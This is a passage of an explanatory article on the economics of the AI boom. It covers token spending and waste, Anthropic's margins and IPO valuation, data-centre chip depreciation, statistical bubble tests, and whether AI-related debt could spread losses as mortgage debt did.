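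These figures are probably too high as estimates of use value, because people tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Someone who wants $98 to stop using a chatbot might stop using it if the price rose from nothing to $30. Even if the true value were a quarter of the estimate, a typical user of a free chatbot would be getting nearly $25 of value a month for nothing. But the lab earns nothing from these users unless they subscribe or it sells advertising.

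### Repeat customers and wasted tokens

A customer's second year of spending is better evidence of value than the first, because by then they have tried the product. Rijo notes that Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that for every $1 a group of customers spent in the autumn of 2025, the same group was spending about $9 a year later. Customers who leave or cut back lower the figure, and new customers can't make up for them.

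That increase is hard to explain if most buyers thought they were wasting their money. But the people who approve the spending often don't know what it achieves, and some employers encouraged staff to use AI for its own sake. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use $250,000 of tokens. Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used, and some ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank. Axios reports that an executive eventually told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May 2026. Michael Burry was therefore right to complain about "tokenmaxxing" in at least some large companies.

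AI suppliers have little reason to discourage customers from using an expensive model for work that a cheaper one could do. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, who points out that Anthropic earns more when customers do this.

Other companies bought AI for fear of falling behind their rivals. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* calls the extra they paid a "FOMO premium" ("fear of missing out"). Average monthly spending on tokens by Ramp's customers rose thirteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026. Fear can also lead a company to buy more software licences than it needs. If it buys 1,000 seats at $20 a month and only 300 people use them, it pays $67 a month for each user. The supplier's revenue looks healthy until the company checks how many people use the software when the contract is up for renewal.

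Some buyers began to question how much they were spending on AI. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then capped employees' use. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising bill with more useful features for Uber's customers. Microsoft also cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code. In June, Sam Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

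A company may cap spending on a tool that is still worth buying. Suppose an engineer's first $100 of tokens saves $500 of work and the next $100 saves only $50. The company gains $350 on the full $200, but it would gain $400 if it stopped after the first $100. Uber's decision fits this pattern, since it limited its use of AI coding tools but did not abandon them. The trials measured the average effect of having AI, so an employer can't use them to decide when to stop spending.

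Nobody has measured how much of all AI spending is wasted, but Ramp's figures give a hint. Among the top 1 per cent of firms, spending per employee fell by almost 10 per cent in August, when many engineers were on holiday and companies were cutting costs. If most of the earlier use had been for show, spending should have stayed down, but by October it had risen to a new high. This evidence is weak because the top 1 per cent is a small group and Ramp often revises its figures.

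Companies are also using AI for different types of work. Customer-service teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found some of the clearest gains from AI in customer service. But engineering still accounted for 72 per cent of the spending, and most other departments spent little.

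### Are customers paying less than AI costs to supply?

A customer may get good value only because the seller is losing money on the sale. Critics have long suspected this of flat-rate subscriptions, which let people use AI heavily for a fixed fee. In March 2026, Forbes reported an estimate by Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, that a subscriber to Anthropic's $200-a-month plan could use $5,000 of compute.

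Anthropic's loss depends on whether that $5,000 is what the compute costs Anthropic or what it would charge for the same tokens without a subscription. Running its models for customers cost Anthropic about 15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $5,000 of tokens at the normal price would cost about $750 to supply. Anthropic would still lose $550 a month on such a customer, but it could make up the loss from subscribers who use much less.

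Anthropic's accounts suggest that its subscribers as a group paid more than it cost to serve them. According to Sacra, subscriptions brought in 21 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who pay for what they use supplied the rest. If the share was the same in the first half, subscriptions earned about $3.4 billion in those six months, while running the models for all customers cost $2.4 billion. This comparison assumes that the $2.4 billion includes the full cost of running the models.

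Anthropic spends 15 per cent of its revenue on serving customers, which leaves a margin of 85 per cent. Palazzolo presents this margin as an answer to doubters in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had put the margin at about 44 per cent, though it may have used a broader definition of cost.

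The 85 per cent leaves out the cost of developing new models, and a lab that stopped developing them would soon lose customers to better rivals. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, with all compute included, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in early 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. Customers in early 2025 therefore paid far less than the full cost of the AI they used, and investors paid the difference. By 2026 investors no longer had to cover the compute bill. Anthropic still had an operating loss in the third quarter, but it would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

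OpenAI hasn't published similar accounts, so its customers may still be paying less than it costs to serve them. Roytburg reports that in early September businesses paid OpenAI an average of 48 cents per million tokens, compared with 90 cents for Anthropic.

When a subsidy ends, customers show how much they value the service. GitHub began charging Copilot users by usage, which shocked those who had relied on a flat fee. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects Anthropic's subscriptions to disappear too. So far, most companies facing higher bills seem to have looked for cheaper ways to use AI instead of giving it up. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some have made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that Ramp's heaviest spenders already buy from several suppliers. This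 makes it easier for them to move work to a cheaper one. These companies evidently consider AI worth paying for, but not the extra price of the best model for many tasks.

### Who gains when tokens get cheaper

Ramp found that the effective price of AI, which is what firms spend divided by the tokens they use, fell by 41 per cent between March and September 2026, from $1.15 per million tokens to 68 cents. It fell partly because labs cut their prices. OpenAI cut the price of one small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent, and Anthropic announced cuts of its own. Customers also switched to cheaper models, and the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September.

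Some other data suggest a smaller fall. March was the peak for the year, and a separate Ramp price guide gives an average of only 72 cents for April, so the size of the fall may depend on the starting month and on how Ramp weights different models. YipitData's *AI & Software* found little change since the start of the year in what large companies paid for models through cloud platforms. However, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a Silicon Data price index was also falling by October.

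A lower price helps customers, but its effect on sellers depends on how much customers increase their purchases. Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million, and the price falls to 60 cents. The table assumes that the value of each extra million tokens falls steadily from $1 to 60 cents, because the company starts with the most useful new tasks.

| Tokens used after the price cut | Customer's bill, and seller's revenue | Customer's gain from the cut |
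|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $60 | $40 |
| 130 million | $78 | $46 |
| 167 million | $100 | $53 |
| 200 million | $120 | $60 |

The customer gains in every row, but the seller's revenue falls unless use grows by at least two-thirds. Use must grow even more to keep profit from falling, because extra tokens cost money to produce. If a million tokens cost 15 cents to produce, the seller's profit was $85 before the price cut. At 167 million tokens, its revenue is back to $100 but its profit is only $75.

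Customers gain less from a fall in the average price if it fell because they switched to a cheaper model, which may do worse work. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of what customers get. If a model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens on a task, the task becomes 50 per cent more expensive. But models have improved quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on a test of advanced science questions had been falling by a factor of 40 a year.

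It is still unclear how much use grows when prices fall. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It found that overall demand responded little to price, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose. At Anthropic, growth in use has outweighed lower prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

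The balance may have shifted since then. Kharazian reported on 11 November that the average price had fallen by another 21 per cent in a month, while total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65 per cent in October. If those figures cover roughly the same period, businesses were getting almost 30 per cent more tokens for nearly the same money.

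## Can revenue from AI services justify the price of shares and data centres?

Businesses that get almost 30 per cent more tokens for nearly the same money have a good deal, but their suppliers need them to spend more. Investors in AI shares and data centres are paying for many years of growth in that spending. A rough calculation can indicate how much growth they need and whether customers could plausibly pay for it.

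### Anthropic's revenue and its $104 billion loss

Anthropic was the first major AI lab to list its own shares, so investors can check its accounts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Multiplying the quarterly figure by four gives $67.8 billion a year, while Anthropic's own annualized figure was about $81 billion at the end of October. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times the monthly subscription fees. This figure is more up to date, but it projects a full year's revenue from one busy month.

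Anthropic warned investors that growth in this measure would slow, perhaps sharply. According to Nolan, growth in actual revenue had already slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, each compared with the quarter before.

Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year as $104 billion, including a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements. Much of that charge came from notes that investors could exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $100 on such terms and the shares they can claim become worth $300, the company records a $200 loss, although no cash has left its account. Anthropic's reported loss was therefore so large largely because investors had come to value the company more highly. Its operating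 loss, which excludes this charge, was about $1.3 billion over the nine months.

The same rise in value raised Amazon's reported profit. Ehsan notes that its second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's charge nor Amazon's gain came from sales to customers.

Sales at the hyperscalers are also growing fast. Amazon's third-quarter cloud revenue rose 39 per cent in a year to $46 billion, and Google's roughly doubled. Spending on AI is larger still. Estimates for 2026 attributed to Goldman Sachs range from $539 billion, quoted in March in Rogelberg's *One AI bubble has already burst* (2026), to $765 billion, cited in May by Wang and Chen.

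### What a price of $1.76 trillion requires

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at that price, close to the $1.76 trillion reported elsewhere. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at only about $1.3 trillion. The two figures almost certainly count different shares. The lower one matches the roughly 13 billion shares Anthropic had in issue. The higher one implies about 18 billion, probably because it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive. The higher figure is the better guide for a buyer, who will have to share future profits with those people.

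Suppose a buyer wants a return of 10 per cent a year for ten years and Anthropic pays no dividends. Suppose also that investors will then pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, and that Anthropic will keep 30 per cent of its revenue as profit:

value needed in ten years = $1.76 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $4.6 trillion

yearly profit needed = $4.6 trillion ÷ 25 ≈ $183 billion

yearly revenue needed = $183 billion ÷ 0.30 ≈ $610 billion

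That is nine times the third quarter's annualized revenue, so revenue would have to grow by about 24.5 per cent a year. If the starting point is the $81 billion figure for October, 22 per cent a year is enough. The answer depends much more on the profit margin and on what investors will pay for profits in 2036:

| Share of revenue kept as profit | Shares at 15 times profit | Shares at 25 times profit | Shares at 35 times profit |
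|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $2,030 billion (40.5% a year) | $1,220 billion (33.5%) | $870 billion (29.1%) |
| 30% | $1,010 billion (31.1%) | $610 billion (24.5%) | $435 billion (20.4%) |
| 40% | $760 billion (27.4%) | $455 billion (21.0%) | $325 billion (17.0%) |

Growth of 24.5 per cent a year from this size is rare but has happened. Amazon's sales grew 23.7 per cent a year between 2012 and 2022, from $61 billion to $514 billion. However, Amazon kept only a few cents of each dollar as profit in its good years and made a loss in 2022.

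There is also a precedent for a 30 per cent margin, since Microsoft kept about 36 per cent of its revenue as profit in its 2025 financial year. But much of Microsoft's income comes from software that costs almost nothing to copy, whereas Anthropic needs compute for every answer. Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19 per cent in the second quarter to 15 per cent in the third, even excluding share-based pay and donation charges. To keep 30 per cent after 21 per cent US federal tax, it would need a margin of 38 per cent before tax. Anthropic would have to match Amazon's growth and come close to Microsoft's margin at the same time.

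The market is probably large enough to support revenue of $610 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites an estimate from Anthropic's prospectus that the world's knowledge workers earn more than $40 trillion a year in wages. The revenue would be about 1.5 per cent of that. An employer could reasonably pay that share of its wage bill for a tool that makes its staff a few per cent more productive, though Anthropic would be competing with other labs for the money.

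Before the listing, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors assumed a price of $2 trillion. It estimated next year's revenue at about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and at $193 billion or more at any of the growth rates it measured from the prospectus. If revenue then grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, a buyer would earn between 2.2 and 4.5 per cent a year starting from the lower estimate, and between 11.4 and 13.9 per cent starting from the higher one. At a price of $1.76 trillion, these returns would be about 1.3 percentage points higher. The buyer would earn either about as much as from a government bond, which yielded about 5 per cent at the time, or much more, and most of the difference would come from a single year's growth.

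The newsletter also estimated how much of the $1.76 trillion price was for future growth, by valuing Anthropic's current revenue at the rates investors were paying for Alphabet's and Meta's. The result was 68 to 74 per cent, compared with 56 to 65 per cent for Facebook when it listed in 2012 and at most 19 per cent for Google in 2004. Facebook's early shareholders did well despite the high price. But the newsletter took most of its comparisons from companies that later became worth more than $1 trillion, so the list leaves out the expensive listings that failed.

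These calculations describe what has to happen on average. If there is a one-in-three chance that Anthropic ends up worthless, it must be worth about $6.8 trillion in the other cases, which would require more than $900 billion of revenue under the central assumptions. Issuing new shares also raises the revenue needed, from $610 billion to about $740 billion if the number of shares grows by 2 per cent a year.

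Investors' estimates seem to have been imprecise. At the opening price of $111.50, the central case required about $695 billion of revenue in 2036. By the fourth trading day, the shares had fallen below the offering price of $83. At $83, the required revenue is a quarter lower, at less than $520 billion.

### How long fibre and chips last

Data centres need revenue too, and the amount depends on how long their equipment can generate it. The telecoms companies of the 1990s had an advantage because optical fibre can last for decades.

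Telecom companies had badly overestimated demand for fibre. Many planned for internet traffic to double every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was only about doubling each year. Better equipment at the ends of the cables also let each fibre carry far more data. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7 per cent of installed fibre was in use. But much of the unused fibre was still usable when traffic caught up.

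The yearly income that equipment must earn, after running costs, comes from a standard formula:

yearly income = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the required return and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. At 10 per cent, $100 of equipment must earn about $26 a year if it lasts five years and about $12 if it lasts twenty. Both amounts are slightly lower than in Wang and Chen's simpler test, which applies the return to the full cost every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it.

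A short life also makes it more expensive to build too early. The table shows what $100 of equipment must earn in each year of use:

| | Lasts five years | Lasts twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| In use from the start | $26 | $12 |
| Idle for the first two years | $49 | $15 |

Sitting idle for two years raises the revenue target by about a quarter for the long-lived equipment and by more than four-fifths for the short-lived equipment. Gavin Baker said in 2025 that there were no "dark" (unused) GPUs, and a shortage protects the owners of chips. But if demand falls behind supply for even a couple of years, they can't wait as long for it to recover as the owners of fibre could.

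People disagree about how long AI chips last. In November 2025 Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years, when new models come out every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers assume lives of four to six years, and that A100 chips, introduced in 2020, were still in heavy use. The buyers disagreed too. Early in 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

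Spreading the cost of chips over three years instead of six doubles the yearly deduction, which can greatly reduce reported profit. The cash spent is the same, so assuming a longer life only delays the deductions. But while a company keeps buying more chips each year, that delay can make its profits look too high for a long time.

Burry and Nvidia could both be right, because a chip can work for six years and still be a bad investment. Suppose $100 of chips earns $40 in its first year, and newer chips push that income down by 30 per cent a year. After five years the chips have earned $111, but discounted at 10 per cent a year, that income was worth about $90 at the start, less than the chips cost. An owner who is short of electricity may also remove chips that still work, because newer ones would do more with the same power. Old chips have kept earning well during a shortage, but that is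 weak evidence of what they will earn after it.

By this formula, if the industry spends $765 billion in 2026 and everything it buys lasts five years, that year's spending must earn about $200 billion a year. If half of the money goes on buildings and power equipment that last twenty years, the figure falls to about $146 billion. Analysts' estimates collected by Ed Zitron put the combined AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about $130 billion in 2026, and the companies have to pay for electricity and staff out of it.

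The comparison is harsh, because many of the data centres had not opened and Meta and Google use many of their chips to improve their own products and advertising. It still shows how much growth the owners are relying on. If they spend as much again in 2027, they will need another $146 billion to $200 billion a year.

### Who would keep the profit

Shareholders could be disappointed even if customers spend hundreds of billions of dollars more, if competition keeps profits low. If Anthropic kept only 10 per cent of its revenue as profit, it would need $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2036 to justify its first-day share price, at a valuation of 25 times profit.

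Jason Furman argued to Krugman that customers can switch models easily and that older models are good enough for most purposes, which suggests that kind of competition. If so, a lab would earn high margins only on the few tasks that need its best model.

Ben Thompson thinks agents may change this, because they tie a model to the software that directs it. A chatbot user can switch by typing the same question somewhere else, but a company that switches agents has to give the new one access to its files and other programs, and its staff have to learn what they can trust it to do. If a lab develops the model and the surrounding software together, a rival's model may do worse in the same role even if it scores as well on tests. The lab could then charge more than the cost of the tokens.

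The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending enormously, which fits with the product being hard to replace. But a temporary shortage of good alternatives would have the same effect, and the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data already buy from several suppliers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, models that Anthropic had released within the previous six months brought in more than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Customers evidently want the latest model, which counts against Furman's view that older ones will do. But Anthropic therefore has to replace its main product about twice a year, at great expense, and a rival with a better model could take its customers quickly.

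Labs also compete with data centre owners for the same money. In the third quarter Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. To earn 38 cents before tax, it would have to cut that share sharply, because it also has to pay staff and the cloud companies that sell its models. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Everyone can gain if the saving comes from more efficient chips, but if it comes from lower rents, Anthropic's shareholders gain at the expense of data centre owners, and an investor who holds both assets would have gains on one partly offset by losses on the other.

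### Statistical tests for a bubble

Some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of share prices so that they don't have to forecast revenue. *Is There an AI Bubble?* uses a model in which today's price is yesterday's price multiplied by a number, plus random noise. If the number is 1, the price moves randomly with no tendency to accelerate. If it is 1.01, the price tends to rise by $1 a day when it is $100 and by $2 a day when it is $200. Economists call this explosive growth, and a bubble should produce it if buyers pay more only because they expect the price to rise further.

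The test re-estimates that number with each day's price. It dates the start of a bubble from the point where the evidence for a number above 1 passes a threshold and stays above it for at least two months. The paper's main improvement is to allow for changes in volatility. An older method misclassifies periods of high volatility as bubbles, and it classed 11 of the 12 companies in the study as explosive after 2022.

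The new test classed six of the 12 that way: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Palantir, TSMC and Micron. It found bubbles at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron that began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the data ended in 2026. It found none at Apple, Microsoft or Amazon over the same period, and none in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, although it found one there in the 1990s.

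These results are weaker than the word "bubble" suggests. About one ordinary share in ten would pass the test's threshold by chance, so one of the six may be a false alarm. Only Micron's estimate was above 1 by more than a normal margin of error. The test also uses only prices, and a share price can grow explosively without a bubble if the company's profits are growing explosively too. Micron makes a type of memory that AI chips need and that was in short supply, so its profits may well have been growing that way.

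The test is also a poor guide to when to sell. It dates the start of the 1990s bubble to April 1995, when most of the Nasdaq's nearly sevenfold rise was still to come. It dates the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but the shares traded at $147 that November, the highest price the paper gives for them. This kind of test can identify a "collapse" when a price has only stopped accelerating.

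*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) tries to allow for real technological progress when testing the monthly share prices of the seven largest American technology companies for bubbles. It found explosive price growth at Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia, but not at Amazon, Meta or Apple. Microsoft's episode lasted almost without a break from February 2019 to January 2026, whereas the other paper found no lasting bubble there. An episode that long, starting almost four years before ChatGPT's release, looks more like a rise in a successful company's shares than a bubble. The two papers agree on Alphabet and Nvidia, but the result for Microsoft depends on the method used.

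### Cheaper shares and doubtful earnings

John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, argued in March 2026 that one AI bubble had already burst. Rogelberg reports that Higgins pointed to the price-to-earnings ratio of large technology companies, which had been falling since about October 2025 and was at its lowest since the pandemic. Even at its peak in late 2024, the ratio was only about half as high as in the dot-com boom.

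Part of that fall came from investors who expected AI to work. They sold shares in software companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, each down about 30 per cent since the start of the year, because they feared that AI agents would replace the companies' products. Those sales lowered the average ratio for technology shares.

The price-to-earnings ratio can also fall because profits rise, and Higgins worries that the profits themselves may be the bubble. Suppose a chip company earns $5 a share during a building boom and its shares cost $100. If its customers then cut their orders and earnings settle at $2.50, a buyer who seemed to pay 20 times earnings has paid 40 times what the company can earn in normal years. Higgins also warns that a weaker economy could reduce profits even if demand for AI held up. His argument applies best to chip companies, whose profits depend on their customers'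 capital expenditure, and much less to a company that earns most of its money from advertising.

Share prices since then fit his worry fairly well. Nvidia's value fell by about a fifth, from about $4.5 trillion in March 2026 to $3.6 trillion on 19 November, although it was reporting record sales. Over the same months Microsoft's value rose by about a quarter, from $3 trillion to $3.8 trillion. Investors seem to have become less willing to pay for profits that depend on the building boom, though many other things affect both companies' value.

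November was a bad month for AI shares in general. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that worries about AI pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed, and that Asian markets fell by up to 4 per cent the next morning. That same week, Sam Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Orders for a new listing are weak evidence of that, since some buyers only want a quick profit on the first day.

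Professional investors had already become more cautious about technology shares. From 6 to 12 November, Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers who together managed $461 billion, according to *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. In October, the managers who held more technology shares than their benchmark outnumbered those who held fewer by 37 percentage points. In November the gap fell to 12 points, the largest monthly fall since June 2006. The survey counts managers, so it doesn't show how much money they moved.

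*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of the fund managers surveyed expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020. According to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026), 34 per cent named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely but serious danger) to markets.

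If hyperscalers cut spending, they would have more cash left for their shareholders, at least for a while, but their chip suppliers would lose sales at once. The managers were still betting heavily on those suppliers, and named buying chip shares as the most crowded trade in the market. They also held only 3.6 per cent of their assets in cash, an unusually low level, so they had not prepared for a general crash.

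## Could losses on AI debt spread as mortgage losses did?

If hyperscalers cut their spending, shareholders in chip companies will probably take the first losses. Lenders have far more to lose than they did a year ago, because they now supply much of the money for data centres. Whether their losses would spread to the rest of the economy depends on who the lenders are and where they got the money they lent.

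### From cash to borrowing

Some of the largest technology companies began to borrow heavily even before their own cash stopped covering their AI spending in 2026. Meta nearly doubled its debt in October 2025 by selling $30 billion of bonds and sold another $25 billion in April 2026, as 李 reports in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价* ("Meta pays the price for burning cash on AI"). Oracle's long-term debt rose from $96 billion to $149 billion in about a year. By July 2026 the rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to BBB-, one step above junk, according to 中财网's Chinese news item on AI debt, *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026).

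The US Federal Reserve first examined this borrowing closely in its financial stability report of November 2026. Advanced computing accounted for about 31 per cent of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023, according to a summary of the report in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

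Estimates of total AI debt differ because they cover different borrowers and months. The Fed's estimate covers public bonds and some privately sold ones, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Bloomberg's, reported by 华尔街见闻, covers cloud companies and data-centre developers. The Bank of England's covers only hyperscalers, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

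| What the estimate counts | Whose estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing, 2026 to October | Federal Reserve | Over $680 billion |
| AI-related debt issued, 2026 to July | Goldman Sachs | $489 billion |
| Bonds from cloud companies and data-centre developers, 2026 to late October | Bloomberg | Almost $368 billion |
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds, all of 2026 | Bank of England | Over $305 billion |
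| Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding in October 2026 | Federal Reserve | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large companies | Federal Reserve | Over $3 trillion |

Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, add to these sums. Goldman counts almost $200 billion of private data-centre deals since the start of 2025. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reported that such funds charged AI companies about the same interest rates as other borrowers. If loans to AI companies are riskier, those rates were too low.

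Other lenders take chips as security. Anthropic raised $35 billion in June 2026 through a deal backed by chip leases and a Broadcom guarantee, 赵 reports in *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升* ("Burning cash on AI gets more expensive"). The $63 billion deal with Blackstone followed in October. Investors can also buy securities backed by rent from finished data centres, but that market was worth only tens of billions of dollars at the end of 2025.

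The $3 trillion in the table consists of promises by Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and is separate from their debt of about $800 billion. The Fed does not discount these promises, so an agreement to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, although at 6 per cent interest it is worth less than $10 billion today. The total also includes guarantees, counted at the most the companies could have to pay. But the companies would still owe much of this money if demand for AI fell short.

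### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how a company can make such promises while reporting little debt. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to own the site. Blue Owl's funds put in about $3 billion and own 80 per cent of the venture, and Meta owns the rest. The funds hold their stake through a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor, which borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds to asset managers such as PIMCO.

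Meta will run the site and pay rent to the joint venture. Beignet will use its share of the rent to pay the bondholders. Because Beignet is the borrower, the $27 billion does not count as Meta's debt. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to renew, so the rent commitment it has to report is much smaller than it would be under a 20-year lease.

Few investors would lend for over twenty years against a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee, which is meant to make sure that bondholders get their money back. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference. For example, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the site were worth $8 billion, Meta would owe $12 billion. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, according to Meta's announcement of the deal.

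S&P described a 2026 deal for another Meta data centre, in El Paso, Texas, as almost a copy of the Louisiana one. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80 per cent of that project, and their vehicle sold $12.55 billion of bonds due in 2048. The bondholders depend on rent that starts in 2028 and could continue for 20 years. 赵 reports that they have no direct claim on the buildings and that Meta can leave without penalty if a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months.

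S&P rated the El Paso bonds A+, one step below Meta itself, so their buyers are relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay. If returns on AI are disappointing, Meta's shareholders will bear the loss first. The weakness of Meta's guarantee is that it would cost the company most when data centres everywhere had lost value, including the ones Meta owns outright.

By July 2026 the Louisiana bonds had fallen to about 96 cents on the dollar. The El Paso bonds yielded about 7.5 per cent, roughly half a percentage point more than the Louisiana ones, so investors were asking for a higher return on new AI debt. On $27 billion of debt, half a point adds $135 million a year in interest. But the Louisiana bonds still yielded about as much above the government bond rate as when Beignet issued them, so most of their fall in price seems to reflect a general rise in interest rates.

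Meta also announced in July that it would expand the Louisiana site from about 2 gigawatts to 5 and raised the expected cost to $50 billion. 财联社's *贝莱德拟发逾120亿美元债券 为Meta得州数据中心提供融资* (2026), a Chinese report on the El Paso bonds, says that Meta alone will own the expansion. The joint venture will therefore own only part of the finished site.

### Why mortgage losses spread and dot-com losses did not

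Shareholders lost $4.4 trillion in the dot-com crash, but the American economy shrank by less than 1 per cent in the recession of 2001. The mortgage bonds that Ospina and Uhlig studied lost less than $350 billion. Yet in the recession that began in late 2007, the economy shrank by about 4 per cent and unemployment reached 10 per cent. Banks also lost money on CDOs and on loans they had kept, but the size of the losses alone can't explain why the second recession was deeper.

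Most owners of internet shares had bought them with their own money. If a fund's $100 of shares fell to $22, its investors were $78 poorer, but the fund did not owe that money to anyone. A bank, however, might have bought $100 of mortgage bonds with $3 of its own money and $97 it had borrowed. If those bonds lost $4, the bank could no longer repay everyone, so each lender had a reason to ask for its money back before the others did.

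The investment bank Bear Stearns was in nearly that position. At the end of 2007 it had $11.8 billion of its owners' money against $383.6 billion of liabilities, the FCIC found, and it was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. When lenders refused to renew such loans, banks had to sell bonds quickly, which lowered prices and caused losses at other banks that held similar bonds. Lenders could not tell which banks were insolvent, so sound banks also found it hard to borrow.

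Homeowners had also borrowed, so a modest fall in house prices could wipe out all the money a family had put into its home. Many of these families cut their spending, so businesses outside housing cut jobs.

Heavy borrowers failed after the dot-com boom as well. Telecoms companies had sold bonds to pay for their networks, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in America until then. But insurers, pension funds and mutual funds held many of the bonds and had not relied on overnight loans to buy them. They lost a lot of money without starting a run on the banks. The Fed compares data centres with this telecoms boom, which may be a better precedent for AI debt than either Pets.com or subprime mortgages.

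### AI debt and mortgage debt compared

AI debt is still smaller relative to the economy than mortgage debt was in 2007. The $1.1 trillion of public AI debt is between 3 and 4 per cent of American GDP. In 2007 subprime mortgages were about 9 per cent, and all home mortgages were more than 70 per cent. Adding the $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees would bring the AI figure to about 13 per cent, though that overstates what the companies are likely to lose.

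The holders are also different. According to the Fed, the riskier slices of data-centre debt belong mainly to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses) and other private lenders. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, including their dealings with big technology companies, utilities and private credit funds. If they lost a tenth of that, about $100 billion, they would lose less than the six largest banks earned in 2025. That would hurt, but most of these banks could probably absorb it.

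Much of the debt is long-term. Buyers of the El Paso bonds can sell them, but they can't demand early repayment. Private credit funds are more exposed if their investors want their money back. Some funds had already been limiting withdrawals, according to Yicai's summary of the Fed's report. Such limits frustrate investors but keep the funds from having to sell loans in a hurry.

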